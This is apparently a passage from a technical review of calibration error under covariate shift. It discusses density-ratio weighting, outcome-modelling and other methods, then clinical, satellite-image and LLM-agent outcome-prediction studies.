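Early work on calibration under covariate shift mostly used the weights to correct a model rather than to measure its error. Pampari and Ermon proposed weighting the loss function of any standard recalibration method by w(x). They tested this with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the model's outputs, and temperature scaling, which divides the outputs by a single number before turning them into probabilities.

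In one test, they trained a network to tell two kinds of photograph apart, with a class ratio of 1 to 4 in the source and 4 to 1 in the target. Ordinary temperature scaling left an expected calibration error of 0.124 in the target. Weighting reduced it to 0.030, almost as low as the 0.027 achieved with target labels. However, they created the shift by changing the class proportions, and they calculated exact weights from those proportions. Such a shift is label shift, and it is also covariate shift only if each photograph determines its class with certainty.

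Pampari and Ermon's results were less consistent when they had to estimate the weights. Across 20 transfers between collections of real images, weighting improved Platt scaling in 18 but temperature scaling in only 11. In one transfer, from Amazon product pictures to photographs taken with a good camera, weighted Platt scaling raised the error from 0.082 to 0.125. They suspect that the classifier used to estimate the weights had overfitted, or that there were too few cases for recalibration. When they added enough noise to the exact weights in their controlled tests, weighted recalibration became worse than no recalibration.

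Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, derived an upper bound on the squared calibration error in the target population. The bound is the weighted squared distance between predictions and source outcomes, plus a penalty for errors in the classifier that estimates the weights. It is useful as an objective to minimise, but not as an estimate of miscalibration. In the running example, the squared calibration error is 0.014, but the bound is about 0.32 even with perfect weights, mostly because the outcomes are random.

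Their method also transforms the inputs into features that make the two populations hard to tell apart, which keeps the weights small. They tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS), photos of house numbers (SVHN) and pictures of office objects. The table shows some of the expected calibration errors, averaged over ten runs.

| Source and target | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | With weights | With weights and new features |
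|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| MNIST to USPS | 21.3% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| MNIST to SVHN | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| Office objects, camera to Amazon | 35.1% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 21.3% |

Weighting alone worked very well from USPS to MNIST but did worse than ordinary temperature scaling from MNIST to either of the other digit collections. The estimated weights also varied greatly between runs on the same data.

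Pampari and Ermon likewise estimated their weights from features chosen to make the populations look alike. This reduces the noise but can hide the error. If the new features merged kinds A and B, the risk at the merged input would rise from 0.4 in the source to 0.543 in the target. The shift would no longer be a covariate shift in those features, and no weights based on them could correct it.

### A guarantee for the weighted curve

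Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved when weighting is certain to work. They divide the scores into B bins and estimate the target event rate in each bin by the weighted average of the source outcomes. They consider two conditions on the density ratio:

- Condition A: w(x) is known exactly and is bounded. Their theorem also needs a lower limit, so that w(x) always lies between L and U, with L above zero.
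- Condition B: some method estimates w(x) so well that its largest error over all inputs approaches zero as the samples grow.

Under condition A, with probability at least 1 − α, the error in every bin is at most

c × (U/L)² × √(B ln(6B/α) / 2n),

where c is a constant and n is the number of source cases, which must be large enough. The estimated event rates therefore approach the true ones, whatever the distribution of the data. Under condition B they still do, but without a stated rate.

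The guarantee is conservative. In the running example, U/L is 1.5 / 0.25 = 6, so the limit is 36 times as large as without a shift. Restoring the original limit would take about 1,300 times as many cases, whereas judging by the effective sample size, 1.375 times as many would be enough. Condition A also excludes unbounded ratios, such as w(x) = eˣ, which are the subject of *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*.

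Gupta and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if w is unknown and can take any form. Suppose a group makes up one in a million source patients and a tenth of target patients. A source sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include none of them, so it provides no information about a tenth of the target. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the assumptions should be made when estimating w. They argue that if condition B fails even with unlimited data, w is probably so irregular that calibration without further assumptions is impossible too.

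### Modelling the outcome instead

*Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) describes another approach, which avoids density ratios. An analyst fits a model η̂(x) of the outcome on source data and averages its predictions over the target inputs. In the running example, source outcomes give the right risks for kinds A and B. Averaging these risks over the target patients who score 0.4 gives 0.543 again, and so the same index.

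This works only if η̂ is more accurate than f at the inputs where f is miscalibrated. If η̂ also gives 0.4 to both kinds, the estimated index is zero. An η̂ fitted with the same method and features as f is likely to repeat some of f's mistakes.

Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches, and their estimate fails only if both η̂ and the weights are wrong. At each score, they average η̂ over the target patients, then add a correction, the weighted average of Y − η̂(X) over the source patients. Suppose η̂ is 0.4 for both A and B but the weights are right. The correction is (100 × (−0.2) + 600 × 0.2) / 700 = 0.143, and adding it to 0.4 gives the correct rate of 0.543. If η̂ is right but the weights are wrong, the correction averages zero and the rate is again 0.543.

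Białek and colleagues propose a hybrid, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE). It fits a map from the score to the probability of the outcome, using weighted source data. This map estimates the target's calibration curve rather than η at each input, so it could also supply the score-level index. Białek and colleagues use it to estimate measures such as accuracy. If the model in the running example predicts an event whenever the score is above 0.5, the estimated rates of 0.543 and 0.9 give an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 0.457 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.59 in the target, down from 0.66 in the source.

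They tested PAPE on US census data from all 50 states, with five tasks, such as predicting a person's income bracket or employment, and five types of model. They trained each model on data from 2015, fitted PAPE with data from 2016 and applied it to 2017 and 2018. After they removed small datasets and models that did worse than chance, 959 combinations of model and dataset remained, with 36,557 batches of 2,000 people in total. For each batch, they compared the estimated performance with the actual performance. The table gives the average error, in units of the standard error for a batch of 2,000.

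| Method | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume performance has not changed | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Calibration curve without weights | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting of the measure itself | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The F1 score combines the share of predicted events that happen with the share of actual events that the model predicts. Even a perfect forecast of the expected performance would be off by about 0.8, because each batch varies by chance, so PAPE is close to the best possible result. But an unweighted calibration curve is also fairly close, so most of the improvement over assuming no change is possible without the density ratio. The conditions are also easy for weighting, with few features and one or two years between source and target. Białek and colleagues expect PAPE to need much more data as the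 number of features grows.

### Training the model with Expectation Consistency Loss

Dong and colleagues avoid density ratios by training the model to meet their condition for an unchanged calibration curve. They add a second output to the network and train it on source labels to estimate the true probabilities at each input. Expectation Consistency Loss is the average difference between these estimates in the source and the target, among cases with the same confidence. They train the network to keep this difference small while still classifying the source images correctly.

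If the source curve lies on the diagonal and the second output is accurate, the loss equals the score-level index in the target, which is 0.10 in the running example. The method therefore relies on an outcome model, which may be wrong about target inputs.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on three groups of image datasets: the digit collections MNIST, USPS and SVHN; PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches; and ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same 1,000 classes. In each test, one dataset was the target and the others in its group were the source. They compared it with eight other approaches, including TransCal, distributionally robust learning (DRL) and PseudoCal, which creates artificial target data by blending images. The table gives expected calibration errors averaged over ten runs, and its last column gives the error after recalibration with target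 labels.

| Target and network | No recalibration | TransCal | DRL | PseudoCal | Expectation Consistency Loss | With target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 27.3% | 26.9% | 22.3% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 61.9% | 63.7% | 23.7% | 52.4% | 21.5% | 1.0% |
| PACS photographs, ResNet50 | 22.3% | 22.2% | 9.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% | 3.8% |
| PACS cartoons, Wide-ResNet50 | 25.4% | 23.7% | 8.4% | 16.2% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
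| ImageNet sketches, ViT-L | 55.8% | 32.7% | 27.1% | 15.7% | 12.9% | 1.5% |

Among methods that use no target labels, the new loss had the lowest error in nearly all of the 24 combinations of target and network. Its lead over the next best method was often small, but the next best method varied by target. Changes in accuracy ranged from −1.5 to +2.1 percentage points.

TransCal, which uses importance weights, often had little effect. This fits Dong and colleagues' criticism that weighting is unstable when ratios are large. But the datasets are an extreme test, because hardly any photograph looks like a sketch. The density ratio is therefore barely defined, and every method has to extrapolate. On the ImageNet sketches, the error without target labels was almost nine times as large as with them (last column).

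### Target inputs that are absent from the source

Suppose a tenth of target patients are of a new kind, D, with a predicted risk of 0.3. The rest are a mixture of A, B and C as before. Weighted source data still give an index of 0.10, because the source has no patients of kind D. The true index is 0.9 × 0.10 plus a tenth of the error for kind D. That error may be anywhere from 0 to 0.7, so the true index lies between 0.09 and 0.16.

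The unlabelled data can at least reveal the problem, because a classifier can recognise every patient of kind D as a target patient. An estimate of the index should report the share of such patients and the resulting range for the index. With many features, it is harder to tell which patients are really new, because almost every input is unique.

Extrapolation sometimes works. In one of Dong and colleagues' simulations, the source and target inputs filled squares of the same size, with the target square shifted so that 36% of it lay outside the source square. Their method still had the lowest calibration error. But without target outcomes, an analyst cannot tell whether the pattern in the source data continues outside the source region.

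### A wrong density ratio

Suppose the classifier estimates h = 0.3 for kind A instead of 0.2. The weight becomes 0.43 instead of 0.25, the event rate at a score of 0.4 becomes 0.511, and the estimated index falls from 0.10 to 0.08.

Analysts can look for such errors without outcomes. The weights should average about 1, and here they average 1.07. The weighted source data should also have the same mix of inputs as the target, but here kind A makes up 16% of the weighted source and 10% of the target. These checks are effective with a few features, but with many, the average of each feature may match while important combinations do not, much as checking calibration within groups can miss errors in smaller groups.

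### A hidden change in η

Importance weighting cannot detect a change in the risks themselves. Consider three target hospitals with the same mix of patients, which differ only in the true risk of kind B:

| True risk of kind B | Event rate at a score of 0.4 | True ICI | Estimate from weighted source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.371 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.543 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

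The unlabelled data from the three hospitals are the same apart from chance, and so are the source data. Any method that uses only these data must produce the same estimate for all three hospitals, so it is wrong for at least two of them, and more data or a better classifier would not help.

A different assumption about the shift leads to a different estimate. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, weight the outcome classes instead of the inputs. In the running example, an analyst who assumed label shift might infer the target's event rate from the scores. In the source, 64% of patients with the event and 96% of those without it have a score of 0.4. In the target, 70% of all patients have that score. Under the analyst's assumption, these figures imply an event rate of 81% and an index of 0.26.

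The inputs rule out label shift here, because under label shift kind A would make up at least 16% of patients at any event rate, but it makes up only 10% of the target. Covariate shift can't be tested this way, because an unchanged η is compatible with any mix of inputs. The only direct check is to record some target outcomes. Outcomes for 50 target patients of kind B would usually be enough to tell the three hospitals apart, since the observed event rate would typically be within about 0.07 of the true risk.

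## What studies of shifted populations have found

Calibration usually gets worse, sometimes by a lot, when researchers apply a model to a new population. But in most published studies, the risk at a given input seems to have changed along with the mix of inputs, so few of these studies test a pure covariate shift.

### A simulation with known risks

Ebrahim's simulation, preregistered in October 2026, shows how large calibration errors can be without any shift. He tested three tabular foundation models (TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2), which are neural networks pretrained on many simulated tables. The user supplies a table of patients with known outcomes, and the network outputs a risk for each new patient without fitting any coefficients to the table. He mainly compared these models with a penalised logistic regression.

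The 48 core scenarios combine four relationships between predictors and risk, three event rates (3%, 10% and 30%) and four development sample sizes, from 200 to 3,000 patients. The test patients always come from the same population as the development patients.

Because the true risks are known, Ebrahim could measure error at both the score level and the input level. He calculated the true ICI, a score-level measure that smooths the true risks instead of the outcomes. He also calculated the input-level index, which he calls the "oracle calibration error", as the average distance between each patient's prediction and true risk. He treats this index as secondary and bases his comparisons on the true ICI and the calibration slope, so his main conclusions are about score-level error.

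His label "strongly calibrated" is also less strict than it sounds. Besides the conditions for weaker calibration, it requires 90% of predictions to be within 0.03 of the smoothed curve (0.009 at an event rate of 3%). A model could meet this requirement while making large errors that cancel among patients with the same score.

The foundation models had no general advantage. Their calibration slopes matched the regression's, within a margin set in advance, in 36 or 37 of the 48 scenarios. They were better only with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events.

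Even 3,000 patients often weren't enough for approximate weak calibration. The regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 achieved it in 63% to 83% of samples at event rates of 10% and 30%, but in only 35% to 50% at an event rate of 3%. TabICLv2 did much worse, probably largely because of the fixed setting that makes its predictions too extreme.

These results depend on the scenarios. Ebrahim also drew 1,000 designs at random, varying features such as the number of predictors and the correlation between them. Each foundation model's true ICI was more than 0.01 below the regression's in 25% to 38% of these designs, mostly those with small samples and many predictors. It was never more than 0.01 above the regression's. A statistical model of the random designs correctly predicted the results of only 12 to 15 of the 48 core scenarios.

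### Stroke and sepsis patients

Ebrahim then applied the models to real patients. He labels these results exploratory because he had to depart from the registered plan. In two of the datasets, the event rate differed greatly between the source and the target:

| | Stroke | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Patients in the United Kingdom | Admissions that don't meet the Sepsis-3 definition |
| Target | Patients in other countries | Admissions that meet it |
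| Event | Death or dependency at six months | Death during the admission |
| Event rate in source | 80% | 4.9% |
| Event rate in target | 55% | 19% |
| ICI in target | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.14 |
| ICI after recalibration on 500 target patients | 0.014–0.023 | 0.025–0.033 |

The ranges cover the regression and the three foundation models. Every model greatly overestimated the risk in the stroke target and underestimated it in the sepsis target, whatever the size of its development sample.

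Neither shift looks like a pure covariate shift. If the recorded features explained the change in event rate, the average prediction of a good model would have changed with it. In the stroke data, nearly all the errors were probably in the same direction, so an ICI of 0.20 to 0.22 suggests that the average prediction in the other countries was still about 75% to 77%. The different mix of patients therefore accounts for only a few of the 25 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the average prediction for the sepsis target was about 5% to 7%, hardly above the source's event rate.

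The sepsis models used only each patient's age, sex and number of septic episodes. The Sepsis-3 definition requires organ dysfunction, so a target patient is likely to be sicker than a source patient of the same age and sex. η changed because the features did not capture this difference between the populations. The stroke models used 20 features, and the cause of their error is less clear. The populations could have differed in care, in how researchers recorded dependency, or in aspects of illness severity that the features did not capture.

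Better models of the source population did not solve this problem. In the two datasets with a large change in event rate, TabPFN-3.5 had a slightly higher ICI than the regression at every sample size. For death within 14 days of a stroke, where the event rate did not shift in the same way, its ICI was lower than the regression's by 0.024 with 200 development patients and by 0.0005 with 3,000.

### What local recalibration repairs

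Ebrahim recalibrates by fitting the logistic regression that tests for weak calibration to the outcomes of 500 target patients, then using the fitted risks as the new predictions. This corrects most of the error in the stroke and sepsis data because the error was mainly in the overall level of predicted risk.

But patients who had the same score before recalibration still have the same score afterwards. In the target population of the running example, recalibration reduces the ICI to zero but increases the error for kind A from 0.2 to 0.343. Ebrahim likewise distinguishes errors in the level, slope and shape of the calibration curve from errors among patients with the same predicted risk, and writes that "no recalibration can repair" the latter.

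Recalibration also adds noise. If 10% of patients have the event, the event rate observed among 500 of them has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. An error that large matters little if the ICI was 0.20, but a lot if it was below 0.01. In Ebrahim's simulation, where there was no shift, recalibrating models developed on 3,000 patients raised the true ICI of the regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 by 0.004 to 0.011. Using only 100 patients usually made calibration worse, and so did isotonic regression, which fits more of the noise because it can bend the curve in many places. Ebrahim recommends recalibrating on at least 500 local patients if the population differs or the development sample was small, but not if the model already comes from a large sample of the same population.

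*Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports a similar result in fewer patients. The researchers trained a model on volunteers from the first phase of a long-running Alzheimer's study and applied it to people who joined later. The proportion who developed the disease differed by 32.8 percentage points between the two groups. The predictions were not extreme enough, with a calibration slope of 1.72 among the 206 people kept for testing. After logistic recalibration on 205 others, the 95% interval for the slope included 1.

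Isotonic regression on the same 205 people produced a slope of 0.14, which suggests predictions that are far too extreme, but the Brier score improved from 0.140 to 0.120. A possible explanation is that isotonic regression often outputs probabilities at or very near 0 or 1. These have extreme log-odds, so a few of them can dominate the slope while affecting the Brier score much less.

A model recalibrated to a low error on source data can still be miscalibrated in the target population. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), isotonic regression reduced the expected calibration error of kidney disease models to 0.000 on data like those used for training. The models were no longer well calibrated in 100 patients from another database, where 23.7% had the disease instead of 62.5%. The test was deliberately harsh, with seven of the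 24 features missing, so it cannot isolate the effect of the changed patient mix.

Checking a recalibrated model also requires patients whose data were not used to recalibrate it. *External validation and refinement of the Psychosis Polyrisk Score* reports a calibration intercept of −0.984 and a slope of 0.947 for a score that predicts psychosis. The slope was close to 1, so the main error was a general overestimate of the risk. Recalibration changed the intercept to 0 and the slope to 1.003. Logistic recalibration automatically produces values near 0 and 1 on the patients used to fit it, so these two figures alone provide little information about errors in new patients.

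### Similar and dissimilar hospitals

A hospital with no patients to spare for recalibration could choose a model from a similar hospital. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, tested this idea on patients from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They analysed patients who had surgery alone separately from those who also had chemotherapy, with five hospitals in each analysis. They trained models at each hospital to predict recurrence within five years and tested them at the other four.

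Models trained on surgery-alone patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital had an average ICI below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama but nearly 0.35 in Graz. Validating them only in Rotterdam would have made them look widely usable.

Bertsimas and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much two hospitals differed. It is zero for identical distributions and increases as they become less alike. Its rank correlation with the ICI was 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. The reported p-values are 0.004 and below 0.001, but they probably overstate the evidence, because the 20 hospital pairs in each analysis are formed from the same five groups of patients.

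The divergence covers the inputs and outcomes together, so it does not distinguish covariate shift from a change in η. The surgery-alone patients at Johns Hopkins and the Cleveland Clinic suggest that η did change:

| | Johns Hopkins | Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Alive without recurrence after five years | 22% | 54% |
| Cancer outside the liver | 6% | 14% |
| Cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue | 13% | 24% |
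| Cancer in the lymph nodes | 64% | 68% |
| Average size of the largest liver tumour | 3.6 cm | 4.0 cm |
| Average number of liver tumours | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The Cleveland patients did far better, although only the number of tumours was in their favour. The hospitals may have treated patients differently, or the patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded, such as tumour genetics.

The difference between two hospitals' average five-year results, a much simpler measure, predicted the ICI at least about as well. Its rank correlation with the ICI was 0.80 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. This makes sense if the predictions hardly change between hospitals. The ICI is always at least as large as the difference between the average prediction and the event rate, so it must then rise as the event rates move apart. But a hospital must know its own recurrence rate to use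 the simpler measure, so it can't be used to estimate the ICI before outcomes are available.

Models with a low ICI were not always useful. Models trained in Graz were reasonably well calibrated in Cleveland, but they gave nearly everyone a recurrence risk between about 20% and 45%. Using them to decide who should get chemotherapy was hardly better than giving it to every patient.

Bertsimas and colleagues also tried to make the models suit a wider range of hospitals. They sorted the training patients into eight groups by predicted risk, then weighted the groups to match a risk distribution from a published meta-analysis. For surgery alone, either this weighting or a version that also adjusted for the features lowered the average ICI for three of the five training hospitals. For surgery with chemotherapy, the simpler weighting lowered it for four of the five. The reductions ranged from about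 5% to more than 50%. Across the pooled test hospitals, the weighted models had a significantly lower ICI (p = 0.037).

They attribute the improvement mainly to correcting for a change in η. This is doubtful because patients with the same features have the same predicted risk and therefore the same weight. Such weights change the mix of patients but not the event rate at any input. They can still help if the models have the wrong form, as in the earlier example where weighting moved a straight line closer to the patients who were common in the target.

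### Shifts over time and a model that transferred well

New treatments can clearly change η. The International IgA Nephropathy Prediction Tool estimates how likely a patient with IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease, is to get much worse. *Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN* tested several versions of the tool on patients who had access to newer drugs. The ICI was above 0.1 for all versions, and the tool overestimated five-year risk in the groups with intermediate or higher predicted risk.

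A change in η can leave a model's ranking of patients intact. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes research that followed seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models remained about as good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, but their calibration got worse. The review attributes the worse calibration to changes in event rates and in the relationship between predictors and outcome.

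Calibration does not always get worse in a new population. *Evaluating a Glioma Transcriptomic Signature Against a Clinical Reference Model* reports the ICI for predictions of 36-month survival among people with a type of brain tumour. It was 0.053 in the patients used for development, 0.067 in an internal validation group and 0.045 in an external group. Differences this small may be due to chance, but the absolute risks transferred fairly well. The paper also reports a cruder average over four equally weighted risk groups, which was 0.064 in the external group. A reader who compared this figure with another study's ICI could mistake a difference in method for an effect of the shift.

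### Satellite images with clouds, noise and blur

Researchers who work with images can create a shift themselves and control its size. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders on four collections of satellite and aerial pictures. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier uses to decide what the picture shows. Eight encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs. The other was a baseline with random filters.

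The researchers trained the classifiers on clean images and tested them on images with artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur, each at five levels of severity. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of each classifier's confidence in its top choice, using 15 bins. The table gives averages, and those for accuracy cover all 16 encoders.

| Test images | Accuracy | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, photograph encoders |
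|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 47% | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Almost all the models became overconfident. Under the heaviest clouds, the satellite encoders had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.5. Apart from sampling noise, the average calibration error at individual images is at least as large as the ECE, so the encoders' confidence was off by more than 0.5 on average.

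Lehmann and colleagues call this covariate shift to the extent that the correct label can still be recovered from the damaged image. Complete cloud cover often makes the label unrecoverable, and even a perfect model would then have to lower its confidence. The artificial damage also produces inputs that almost never occur in the clean training data, so these errors could not be estimated by weighting the clean images.

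Calibration on clean images barely predicted which encoder would be best calibrated under cloud. At cloud level 3, the rank correlation between the two orderings was only 0.07. The Swin-Tiny encoder had the highest ECE on clean images (0.064) and the lowest at cloud level 3 (0.09).

Temperature scaling with 400 clean images did not help under the shift. At cloud level 3, the satellite encoders' average ECE was 0.400 without it and 0.403 with it. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the classifier itself, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

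Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that the satellite encoders did worse because their outputs changed less when the images were damaged, so the classifier's confidence fell less. But Panopticon, one of the satellite encoders, also had fairly stable outputs and made the fewest overconfident errors of this kind. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture and size as well as in training images.

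### Predicting whether an AI agent will succeed

The same problem arises in predicting outcomes for AI systems rather than patients. Testing a coding agent is expensive, so developers would like to stop an attempt as soon as its result is predictable. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, examined a predictor that estimates the probabilities of success and failure from the first steps of an attempt and stops the attempt when either estimate reaches 0.95. The data contained 4,989 attempts by ten agents at 500 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents at a time and tested it on the tenth.

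His measure is the average predicted probability at stopping minus the actual frequency of the predicted result. It tests mean calibration among the stopped attempts, so errors can cancel even between attempts with different scores.

Success predictions were only 1.9 percentage points too high on average across all the agents. But for one agent, gpt-5-mini, the predictor stopped 235 attempts with an average predicted success of about 97%, and only 78% of them succeeded.

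Some of this gap arises because the agents succeed at different rates. Cao adjusted each prediction for the tested agent's overall success rate, a correction that assumes label shift. This reduced the gap for gpt-5-mini from 0.186 to 0.142. The adjustment uses the agent's actual results, so it can help explain an error afterwards but can't prevent it.

To check whether the error depended on a particular training set, Cao also left out two agents at a time and applied the same predictor to both. Within most pairs, the two agents had similar gaps, with median differences of 0.018 for success predictions and 0.039 for failure predictions. Whichever other agent he left out, success predictions for gpt-5-mini were too high, by a median of 0.138, and so were failure predictions for claude-opus-4.6, by a median of 0.111.

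This shift probably includes a change in η. Two agents can take the same first steps but differ in their ability to finish the task, so the same input can have a different probability of success for each agent. The inputs also change because agents write and act differently. Cao's experiments do not separate the effects of these two changes.

Results on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, did not establish whether the predictor's errors for these agents extend to other tasks. The predictor never became confident enough to stop a gpt-5-mini attempt as a success. It stopped 45 claude-opus-4.6 attempts as failures, with a gap of 0.062 and a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.26. Cao recommends checking calibration separately for each new agent before relying on the predictor to stop that agent's attempts.
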